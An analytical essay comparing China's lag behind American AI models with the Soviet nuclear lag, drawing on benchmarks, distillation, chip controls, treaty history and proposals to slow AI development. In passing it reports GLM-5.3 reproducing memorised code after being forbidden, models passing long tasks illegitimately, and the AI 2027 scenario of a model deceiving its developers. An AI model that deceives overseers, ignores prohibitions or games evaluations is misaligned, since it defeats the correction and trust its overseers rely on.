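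A test by the security company Irregular fits the longer figure better. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Irregular also found a possible source of error in separate tests, in which it planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, the model had been helped by code it remembered from training. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced such code even when Irregular forbade it to. American models also use remembered code, so this makes all scores on such tests less reliable, but it does not necessarily make the Chinese lag look shorter than it is.

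### Three percent again

After DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind the best American one. The figure is based on scores on the benchmark LiveBench, where V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the leading Anthropic model scored 83.4, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (2026). Lea had put the gap at about 15% early in the year and 9% in May. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives a figure of 6% for June.

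Converting the 3% into months would require knowing when an American model first scored 81.1. The fall from 15% is still informative, because Lea used the same kind of measurement each time. Part of the fall could come from scores nearing the maximum. If the leader always has twice the follower's odds of solving a task, then when the follower scores 60%, the leader scores 75%, and the follower is 20% behind. When the follower scores 81%, the leader scores about 90%, and the follower is only 10% behind, though their relative ability hasn't changed. This effect might halve the percentage, but it could hardly cut it to a fifth, so Chinese models have probably gained on American models in the kinds of question in LiveBench.

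The ranking looks less favorable to China than the percentage does. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, though V4.1 Flash came sixth, the best position for a DeepSeek model since R1. Lea cautioned that such rankings keep changing.

KrASIA reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a benchmark of difficult programming projects. The American lead in software engineering may have been as short as it was on the Artificial Analysis index.

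In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic. In their account, an American company starts each era by jumping ahead with a new method, and then others work out what it did and catch up. They ran most of the benchmarks themselves and found that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before.

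This pattern fits the lags of 14 months behind GPT-4 and about four months behind o1-preview. But three eras allow only two comparisons, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks for each era partly by taste. Their open model for the first era was Meta's Llama 2, which is American, so the trend is not purely Chinese. They also measure the time needed to match the first closed model of an era, and by then the leader has usually released something better. Catch-up times could therefore keep halving while the backward-looking lag stayed at about half a year.

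### What the public scores leave out

By July, American companies probably had stronger models than the ones outsiders could test. scaling01 thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best work because the legal status of models with dangerous cyber or biological skills was uncertain. This would explain why the best public American score rose so little between April and July. scaling01 also thinks GPT-6 and the next version of Fable had finished training, and that nobody would have talked about China catching up if the companies had released them.

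Unreleased models affect some measures of the gap much more than others. They increase the leader's advantage in points and the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. They change the backward-looking lag only if one of them reached the follower's level before any public model did. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 142 days before Kimi K3 came out. If that version was already as good as the one Anthropic launched, it was better than Kimi K3, and the lower end of scaling01's range rises from 4.4 months to 4.7, an increase of about nine days.

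Computing power is a larger omission. Benchmarks measure how well one copy of a model performs, but a country with more chips can run more copies, and run them faster. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the software company Cursor that Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters, roughly half as many as Kimi K3. Kimi K3 also reasons less efficiently than its American rivals. Moonshot may have matched Opus 4.8 on some tests only by building a model that takes much more computing power to run. Kimi K3's lower price does not prove that it is cheaper to run.

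Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions in July because it was short of computing power, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university's news digest. In a war or an all-out race, this kind of shortage might matter more than a few months' difference in model quality.

Other omissions make the gap look longer than it is. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not adapt its test setup to them. AISI and CAISI also tested American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but the public versions block many dangerous requests. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks. For a criminal without special access, the most useful model for an attack may already be Chinese, even if American models rank higher.

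On balance, the omissions probably make the American lead look too small, mainly because of chips. Correcting for them would not turn a lag of five or six months in general ability into one of several years.

### How much of the progress is borrowed

A Chinese developer that trains its model on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation, can skip some of the work of discovering how to produce them. Since the spring, American companies and politicians have increasingly attributed the short lag to distillation. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies have world-class talent but too little computing power, and that they have stayed close by exploiting loopholes in the export controls and by large-scale distillation. It has accused Moonshot and others of collecting millions of exchanges with its models. Anthropic has an interest in stricter controls, so its account needs outside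 support.

Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company filings and job advertisements and found increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output for training (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). These documents show that the practice is common, but not how many months it saves.

In November, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation. They concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and accused major Chinese developers of using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' outputs. They also found that American firms were helping to supply training data, which complicates the claim that Chinese developers simply stole it.

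The committees' chairmen wrote that Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas such as cybersecurity. Their main evidence is Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3, which appeared less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. This evidence gives more reason to doubt that the gap is safely six months than to lower the estimate, and Barry still estimates a gap of six to seven months for the same model. The committees also had classified briefings, which outsiders cannot assess.

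The Chinese companies have answered only part of this. DeepSeek's denial to Nature's referees covered only R1, a model from January 2025. In late November 2026, Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment on a report that new safeguards against distillation had delayed its next model.

scaling01 tried to find the effect of distillation in the benchmark data. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leading Chinese companies have improved faster than the American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having fewer chips. Distillation on a large scale could have begun then. But scaling01 admits that this is weak evidence. Following is easier than leading, the skills on that index are easy to train for, and the comparison singles out the two fastest-growing Chinese companies.

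Distillation does not make the measured lag wrong, because a model that solves a new problem has the ability to do so, wherever that ability came from. Distillation does matter for estimating how long the lag would be without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities, which come from its own chips, talent and data, from those it derives from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. They pay particular attention to distillation because it may matter a great deal and American companies can do something about it.

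### Where nine months came from

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively. Chinese researchers say the companies' newest models put a hidden statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. By late November, several publications were reporting that China's lag could grow to nine months, and Ahmed put the figure in a headline.

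The nine-month figure seems to come from a conversation inside DeepSeek. Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026) describes the original report, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that the gap could widen from about three to six months to nine if American companies stopped distillation completely. The figure is therefore a conditional forecast by people at one company, and no tester has measured it.

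The forecast is still informative because DeepSeek's researchers know their own methods better than outsiders do. It implies that distillation shortens the lag by three to six months, or a third to two-thirds of what it would otherwise be. That gives some support to the House committees' view that much of the progress is borrowed, but the forecast also implies that Chinese companies would stay within a year of the frontier without distillation. The forecast lag of nine months without distillation may be too low, because the researchers started from a current lag of three to six months. DeepSeek had given the same range for V4's reasoning in April, and it was too short for V4 as a whole.

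They also made the estimate before the US government's latest restriction on chips. Since November 19, data centers in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil have needed a license to host advanced American chips for Chinese users. Renting chips abroad had been legal, and Moonshot had relied on it for most of its Nvidia computing power and for much of the training of Kimi K3. Moonshot has already given up a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia, according to Parekh. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until about mid-February to get a license, so the rule can have had little effect on any model released in 2026.

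Losing overseas computing power may have a large effect on China's lag in 2027. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. A longer interval increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release day as the last one was. The average lag exceeds the release-day lag by half the interval between releases, so going from six months to 12 would add three months to Moonshot's average. Releases by other Chinese companies would reduce the effect on China's overall lag.

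Z.ai has already missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters. One person familiar with the project told reporters that safeguards against distillation partly caused the delay, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. On November 23 the company instead released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

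China's lag in early December depends on how good these later models are. If none of them had surpassed Kimi K3, scaling01's July range of 4.4 to 5.3 months would have grown to between nine and ten months by December 5, even without further restrictions. If GLM-5.4 was as close to the frontier on its release as Kimi K3 had been, the lag is only five or six months. V4.1 Flash's strong result in September makes the higher figure unlikely, but for the lower one to be right, GLM-5.4 would have had to keep pace with four months of new American models. A lag of six to eight months seems the best guess, about the same as in the spring.

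## The two gaps measured in the same way

The Soviet lag of 49 months is a milestone lag, while the best guess of six to eight months for China in late 2026 is mostly a backward-looking lag, so dividing one by the other mixes two measures. Both measures can be calculated for both cases, however, because Epoch AI has dated scores for the leading models and historians have yearly counts of bombs.

### Milestone against milestone

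The milestone for the bomb is a successful test. The nearest equivalent in AI is the day a Chinese model first scored at least as high as a given American one. The table uses the scores Epoch AI calculated from its data of September 1, 2026. It also includes the first two-stage hydrogen bombs.

| Milestone | First American | First Soviet or Chinese | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | July 16, 1945 | August 29, 1949 | 49 |
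| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | November 1, 1952 | November 22, 1955 | 37 |
| GPT-4's score | March 14, 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 19, 2024 | 18 |
| o1-preview's score | September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 20, 2025 | 4 |
| o3's score | April 16, 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 27, 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5's score | August 7, 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 7, 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2's score | December 11, 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 19, 2026 | 5 |
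| GPT-5.4's score | March 5, 2026 | Kimi K3, July 16, 2026 | 4 |

The Soviet Union took almost three times as long to match the first atomic bomb as China took to match GPT-4, and about six times as long as China took to match GPT-5.

Two of the AI lags depend heavily on how close two scores must be to count as a match. If scores within one point count as equal, the GPT-4 lag falls to 15 months and the o3 lag to just under seven, while the others hardly change. The 14-month lag usually given for GPT-4 comes from Epoch AI's older scores, in which DeepSeek-V2 was almost level with GPT-4. In the newer scores, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points behind.

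The last rows probably make China look closer than it is, because the table includes a milestone only once a Chinese model has reached it. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and a stronger version, GPT-5.4 Pro, on the same day. No Chinese model in Epoch AI's data had matched the Pro version by September 1, almost six months later. Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to match GPT-5.2 Pro, which took seven months, compared with five for the standard GPT-5.2.

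CAISI's May tests imply a similar lag of eight and a half months for GPT-5, and its July tests imply six months for GPT-5.2. Five to nine months is therefore a fair range for the milestones of late 2025.

### Four years behind in bombs

For weapons, the backward-looking lag is the time since the United States first had as many bombs as the Soviet Union had in a given year. The American totals are official figures from the Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993). The Soviet totals are estimates by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reprinted in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a page from the Indian disarmament group CNDP. Where the Soviet number falls between two American totals, the calculation assumes that the American stockpile grew steadily during the year.

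| Year | Soviet bombs | American bombs | When the US had the Soviet number | Lag in years | American bombs per Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5 | 299 | 1945–46 | 4.6 | 60 |
| 1951 | 25 | 438 | 1947–48 | 3.7 | 18 |
| 1952 | 50 | 841 | 1948 | 4.0 | 17 |
| 1953 | 120 | 1,169 | 1948–49 | 4.4 | 10 |
| 1955 | 200 | 2,422 | 1949–50 | 5.8 | 12 |
| 1960 | 1,605 | 18,638 | 1953–54 | 6.2 | 12 |

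The lag stayed near four years until 1953, so Soviet factories were adding bombs at about the same pace as American factories had four years earlier. By 1955 the lag was close to six years, and it was still about six in 1960.

The ratio of American to Soviet bombs fell from 60 in 1950 to 10 in 1953 and then changed little, even as the lag in years grew. The American stockpile more than tripled in 1949 but grew by only about 40% in 1955, so by then the United States needed more years to build a tenfold lead. Whether the Soviet Union seemed to be holding its position or slipping after 1953 therefore depended on which measure an official used.

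The Soviet numbers are uncertain because Russia has released very little information about its stockpile, as Kristensen and Norris (2013) point out in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*. But even a large error in the count changes the lag only modestly, because the American stockpile was growing so fast. If the Soviet Union had 25 bombs in 1952 instead of 50, it was 4.7 years behind, and if it had 100, 3.6 years.

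The choice of American numbers matters about as much. The Energy Department counts 50 American bombs in 1948, while Norris and Kristensen's table has 110, as does Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard collection of historical statistics. Using the higher totals makes the Soviet lag nearly five years in both 1952 and 1953. Four years is the better estimate because the Energy Department's official count is the better source.

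The measure can fail over longer periods. In Norris and Kristensen's table, the Soviet Union passed the United States in 1978, with 25,393 warheads to 24,826. But the United States had first owned 25,393 warheads in about 1962, so the backward-looking lag was more than 16 years even though the Soviet Union was ahead. The American stockpile had been shrinking since the late 1960s. The measure only makes sense while the leader is trying to increase the thing being counted. That is true of AI benchmark scores today, but may not stay true of every benchmark.

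Bomb counts also measure quantity, which benchmark scores leave out. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb about as good as the American bomb of 1945, but at the end of that year it had one bomb and the United States had 170. A benchmark score is more like the bomb test than the stockpile. The AI equivalent of the stockpile would be the number of copies of a model that a country can run.

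### The hydrogen bomb

A two-stage hydrogen bomb uses the radiation from a fission bomb to compress a separate charge of fusion fuel, and it can be hundreds of times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The Soviet Union first tested one almost 37 months after the United States did. Matching the first American atomic bomb had taken it a year longer.

That figure depends on a strict definition. In August 1953, nine months after the American test, the Soviet Union exploded a single-stage bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. The lag could be put at nine months if any powerful bomb that used fusion counts. But the American device of 1952 was a huge apparatus with refrigerated liquid fuel, which no airplane could have carried. The United States tested a two-stage design with solid fuel, which is better suited to a usable weapon, on March 1, 1954. The Soviet two-stage bomb, which also used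 solid fuel, followed 21 months later.

All three figures are based on well-documented explosions. Historians usually give the 37-month figure because the two-stage design was the real breakthrough, but a military planner in 1955 might have cared more about the 21-month figure. AI analysts face the same kind of choice when they decide whether a Chinese model must match an American one on a single task, on average, or reliably to count as having caught up.

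The hydrogen bomb also made the number of bombs a poorer guide to military power. Between 1952 and 1955 the American stockpile roughly tripled, while its total explosive power rose from 50 to 2,880 megatons, according to the Department of Energy. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb only in the last weeks of 1955. The United States had 12 times as many bombs that year, so its lead in explosive power must have been far larger.

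### How far the leader moved

A month of lag matters more when the leader is moving quickly. One way to allow for this is to divide each gap by the leader's pace.

The United States had two bombs at the end of 1945 and 170 at the end of 1949, an 85-fold increase. That is 6.4 doublings, or one every seven and a half months. Counting explosive power instead gives 6.7 doublings, and the older American estimates give 5.3. The number of doublings is high partly because the stockpile started so small. The growth from two bombs to nine in 1946 was more than two doublings but added only seven bombs.

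For AI, the pace can be measured in points on Epoch AI's index or in the length of tasks. At 14 points a year, eight months of American progress comes to about nine points. China's lag in matching milestone American models has shrunk much less in points than in months. When GPT-4 was the target, the best models were gaining only six points a year, so the 18 months China took to match it also came to about nine points. The lag behind GPT-5 was less than half as long but covered the same amount of progress. The five months behind GPT-5.2 came to six points.

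The actual scores support this for the later milestones. By the time a Chinese model had matched o1-preview, o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, the best American score was six to nine points above the matched model's. The evidence is less clear for GPT-4. The best American score was ten points above GPT-4's when Qwen2.5-72B came out, but two weeks earlier the difference had been less than four points. Most of the gain came from OpenAI's first reasoning models, released a week before Qwen2.5-72B.

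The task-length measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR (2026) originally found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace has since increased. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), METR's fit as of October gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023, with a 95% range of 104 to 158 days.

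Eight months is about 243 days, so

243 / 129 ≈ 1.9 doublings,

or between 1.5 and 2.3 over METR's range. A model eight months behind should therefore manage tasks a little over a quarter as long as the leader's. If the leader completes 12-hour tasks half the time, which is about METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, the follower should complete tasks of a little over three hours. This is an inference from the American trend, since METR's doubling time describes the frontier and not the Chinese models behind it.

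The range understates the uncertainty in the trend. When METR expanded its test in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. METR also warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours because the models had not solved them legitimately. METR had no usable horizon for GPT-5.5 or several other recent models, so the fitted trend may miss a change of pace in 2026.

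An eight-month lag is about a sixth of the Soviet one in calendar time, but between a quarter and a third of it in doublings. The American lead in AI is larger than it appears in calendar time because AI companies are doubling their models' task length almost twice as fast as the United States doubled its stockpile.

That fraction deserves little weight. Twice as many bombs can destroy roughly twice as many targets, at least while bombs are scarce, but nobody knows what a doubling of task length is worth. It may be worth a great deal at one point and little at another. A model that can finish a week's work alone might change an industry, while one that can finish half a week's work might still need constant help. We can use doublings to compare the Chinese lag of 2024 with that of 2026, or the Soviet lag of 1949 with that of 1955, but not to establish which of the two American leads was worth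 more.

### One bomb and many degrees

A more basic objection to the comparison is that a country gains the ability to destroy a city once it has a working atomic bomb, whereas AI ability rises by degrees. Nothing in particular happens on the day a Chinese model reaches GPT-5's score. On this view, closing the 49-month gap changed the Soviet Union's strategic situation, while closing the eight-month gap only makes Chinese models somewhat more capable.

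The objection is largely right about general benchmark scores. GPT-5's score of 150 is a convention, and GLM-5.1 did not suddenly become more useful when it passed that score. But the contrast with the bomb is less sharp than it looks, because Soviet military power also grew gradually. The Soviet Union had one bomb at the end of 1949, five a year later and 25 the year after that. The first test mattered immediately mainly because it showed American leaders that more Soviet bombs would follow. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb within five months.

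Some AI abilities may also work as thresholds. Autonomous hacking is the best candidate, because an attack that gets nine-tenths of the way into a network may achieve nothing. In the joint tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 earned only partial credit on ExploitBench, but it completed the simulated attack on a company network once. Four publicly available closed models had already done so, so the two institutes remarked that such successes were no longer confined to a few models.

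How sharp such a threshold is can be estimated from CAISI's scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of success. To go from succeeding 5% of the time to succeeding 95% of the time, a model's odds must rise from 1 in 19 to 19 to 1, a factor of 361. That takes

400 × log₁₀(361) ≈ 1,020 points.

If GPT-5 was level with DeepSeek V4, as CAISI found, American models gained roughly 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that pace, the 1,020 points that take a typical task from nearly impossible to nearly certain would take about 19 months, more than twice the Chinese lag. CAISI's formula gives every task the same slope, so individual tasks can make this transition faster than the formula implies. Still, the calculation supports the objection, since few abilities are likely to arrive in a single release.

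Repeated attempts complicate this. Take a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time. V4, with a fourteenth of the odds, completes it about 6.6% of the time. If V4 makes ten independent attempts, its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.066)^10 ≈ 0.50.

Ten attempts would thus make up for the whole eight-month lag, provided that one success is enough and failures are only minor setbacks. Both conditions can hold for someone using a downloaded model to attack a poorly defended network. The Soviet bomb program met neither condition in 1949, when Reactor A needed about two months at full power to make enough plutonium for a single bomb.

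The weakest assumption here is that attempts are independent. A model that lacks a necessary skill will fail however often it tries. Kimi K3's result on ExploitBench may be an example. A model with a 6.6% chance on each of the 41 tasks would complete almost three attacks on average, but Kimi K3 completed none. Retries probably shorten the effective lag by months for some attacks and not at all for others.

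For abilities of this kind, the date of the first success is a meaningful milestone, much like the date of a bomb test. The closest AI counterpart to the 49 months is therefore probably the delay before Chinese models could also build complete attacks without human help. GLM-5.3 could do this at most four and a half months after the launch of Mythos Preview. The comparison is still imperfect, because everyone who saw the evidence in September 1949 understood which ability the Soviet Union had gained, whereas nobody can be sure that hacking is the AI ability that will matter most. If another ability proves decisive, such as automating AI research, neither Epoch AI's scores nor the history of the bomb can show how long China would take to match it.

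## How much time a regime needs and how much a lead provides

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, and China trails the United States in AI by four to nine months. Either period is long enough to build an international regime only if governments can agree on one quickly enough. As a rough guide, five well-known arms agreements took between three weeks and more than nine years to reach. Much of that variation comes from what each agreement had to control, and the rest comes from the starting date used.

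### From proposal to treaty

| Agreement | Start of count | Signature | Entry into force | Months to signature | Months to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | December 8, 1953 | October 26, 1956 | July 29, 1957 | 35 | 44 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | December 4, 1961 | July 1, 1968 | March 5, 1970 | 79 | 99 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | November 18, 1981 | December 8, 1987 | June 1, 1988 | 73 | 78 |
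| Washington Naval Treaty | November 12, 1921 | February 6, 1922 | August 17, 1923 | 3 | 21 |
| Test ban, final talks | July 15, 1963 | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | under 1 | 3 |
| Test ban, from the first proposal | April 2, 1954 | August 5, 1963 | October 10, 1963 | 112 | 114 |

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency to the UN in December 1953, and the IAEA's statute came into force 44 months later. At that pace, a treaty proposed on the day of the first American test would have come into force in March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. But the IAEA had a much easier task than the authority that Lilienthal's consultants designed in 1946. It owned no mines and required neither great power to give up a bomb or open a plant to inspectors. It adopted its first rules for inspecting reactors only in 1961, more than seven years after Eisenhower's speech.

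The Non-Proliferation Treaty took twice as long as the whole American monopoly on the bomb. In 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for such a treaty. American and Soviet diplomats then argued for years about whether NATO could share American nuclear weapons with West Germany, and they submitted identical drafts only in August 1967. China tested its first bomb in the meantime. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested keep their weapons. The others agreed not to build any in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks.

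In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment of new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range ones. The Soviet government saw no reason to trade missiles it had for missiles the United States had not yet deployed, and it walked out of the talks two years later, when the American missiles arrived. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped insisting that a deal on these missiles also limit American missile defense. The two governments then moved quickly, signing the INF Treaty just over nine months later. The treaty abolished these missiles on both sides and let each country's inspectors into the other's bases.

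The Washington Naval Treaty is the best example of a fast agreement on a major weapon. On the first day of the conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap 30 American battleships and battlecruisers, finished or under construction, and named the British and Japanese ships he wanted scrapped in return. The powers signed 12 weeks later. Britain and the United States accepted equal limits, and Japan accepted a limit three-fifths as high. All three wanted to save money. None needed inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés can watch. The treaty took another 18 months to come into force, but the United States suspended work on its new battleships within days of signing.

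Negotiators agreed on the test ban nine years after Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing in April 1954. They spent most of that time disagreeing about inspections. Underground explosions can resemble earthquakes, so the Americans wanted to visit suspicious sites on Soviet soil. In July 1963 the negotiators left out underground tests and finished the text in ten days. The treaty banned all other tests, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory with improved versions of the air filters and listening stations of 1949.

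The Washington treaty also looks slower if measured from Senator William Borah's request for naval talks in December 1920, nearly 14 months before the signing.

None of the three slow agreements would have fitted into nine months. Even the IAEA's statute took almost four times that long to reach signature. The two fast negotiations would have fitted into four months, but in both cases the governments had already decided they wanted a deal and had chosen something they could check from a distance. Neither was true of the Baruch talks, which took six and a half months from speech to vote.

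### When the clock starts

Comparing these durations with the lag alone assumes that governments begin negotiating on the day the leader first has the dangerous ability. They could begin earlier. The time available before the follower has it too is

time available = time until the leader has the ability + lag.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb 84 months after the Manhattan Project began in August 1942, with 35 months to the first American test and 49 more to the Soviet one. That would have been enough time to set up the IAEA, or even to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty up to its signature. The Allied governments gave up more than a third of this time by waiting until after Hiroshima to propose international control, though a wartime offer would have meant officially revealing the project to Stalin.

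Suppose the leading American company is two years from the AI ability that governments worry about most, and China is eight months behind. Governments that start now would have 32 months before China reaches it, which is four times the lag but still slightly less than it took to get the IAEA's statute signed. Starting early therefore matters more for AI than it did for the bomb, because the lag is a much smaller share of the available time. It also requires governments to agree on a danger that nobody has yet seen. Physicists in 1942 could say fairly exactly what a bomb would do, while AI researchers still disagree about which ability to regulate.

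Chinese companies often publish their models' weights, so the end of the US lead would spread dangerous abilities further than the end of the nuclear monopoly did. In 1949 only one more government got the bomb. Once a Chinese open-weight model has a dangerous ability, anyone with enough computers can use it, and a treaty signed afterwards cannot recall the copies.

### Making a lead last

In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argued that the United States should use export controls to keep its lead. He expected that by 2026 or 2027, making AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He was unsure how long that would last, but he thought that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help build better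 AI.

If AI made the leader's research ten times faster, an eight-month lead would contain 80 months of progress at the old pace, or almost seven years. But the follower's research would speed up in the same way eight months later. The lead would become permanent only if the leader used those eight months to do something the follower could not undo, such as building weapons that make the follower's useless or cutting off its access to chips for good.

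A rival government that expects to be permanently dominated in eight months may try to prevent it by stealing the leader's models, sabotaging its data centers or threatening war, and it would be much less willing to sign any agreement. Stalin reacted to a far slower threat by building a bomb at enormous cost. Amodei partly answers this in his essay by arguing that equality would be dangerous too. With as many chips as the United States, he wrote, China could probably direct more of its talent and money toward military uses. That is a reason to want a lead, but it does not reduce the danger during the months when the leader tries to make that lead permanent.

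Events since then have given the argument little support. The same essay put the lag at seven to ten months, and in November 2026 Amodei wrote that American companies were rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. These ranges are too similar to show a growing lead. Supporters of export controls can fairly reply that the controls had large gaps, such as chip rental abroad, until November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a license, and that China had ordered few of them. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, the controls may have their main effect only in 2027.

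### Spending a lead on caution

Others would use the lead to slow down. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes what might happen with and without a slowdown. In the fall of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain finds evidence that its newest model is deceiving it, while its Chinese rival is about two months behind. In one ending, a committee of officials and executives decides to keep going, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they return to an older model that is easier to monitor, bring in outside researchers, and give OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies to make up for the delay. The United States keeps control of its AI and later makes a deal with China.

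The happier ending works only because the safety research succeeds within a few months. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario, did not present this ending as a recommendation. Eli Lifland, a member of the group who co-wrote the scenario, is now openly skeptical that so short a delay could be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. The usual answer is that AI will do much of the safety research itself, so that a few months could contain years of work, but Lifland calls the companies' plans for this "nebulous". Nobody has yet shown that AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up research on making AI more capable, so the burden of proof is on those who would rely on that speedup.

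Amodei now wants to slow down, though not to stop. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), from September, called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law on frontier AI and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking. One was a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei gives better security and alignment as the main reasons and calls the delay "very substantial" in such a close race.

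Six weeks is 42 days. Four months is about 122 days and eight months about 243, so

42 / 122 ≈ 34% and 42 / 243 ≈ 17%.

In calendar time, Anthropic's delay would use up a third of a four-month lead, or a sixth of an eight-month one. These are upper limits. Only Anthropic delayed, so the American lead over China would not shrink if OpenAI or Google released an equally good model in the meantime. Anthropic's researchers also kept working, so the model should start from better methods in January than it would have in November.

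The AI Futures Project's simulation suggests that this second effect is very large. In it, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. A different measure has more effect. Amodei proposes that after training a significantly better model, a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to this throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

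*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long each measure would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far better than any human. The table compares these delays with the two leads. It assumes that every American company adopts the measure and that China does not slow down.

| Measure | Postpones | Delay | Share of a four-month lead | Share of an eight-month lead | Estimate by |
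|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | about 2% | about 1% | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | automated AI research | about 14 days | 11% | 6% | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | superintelligence | 37 days | 30% | 15% | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | superintelligence | 126 days | 103% | 52% | Gould and Bostock |

A short wait produces a longer delay because it applies to each new model, and slower research on one model also delays the next. Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is still modest because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these figures depend on forecasting something that has never happened. Lifland stresses that they are the middle values of very wide ranges, so the order of the measures is probably more reliable than the number of days.

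Critics consider the steps far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous stage, so a 14-day wait for each would total 84 days. Amodei replies to calls for a full stop that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build such AI first. His essay presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and a small first step.

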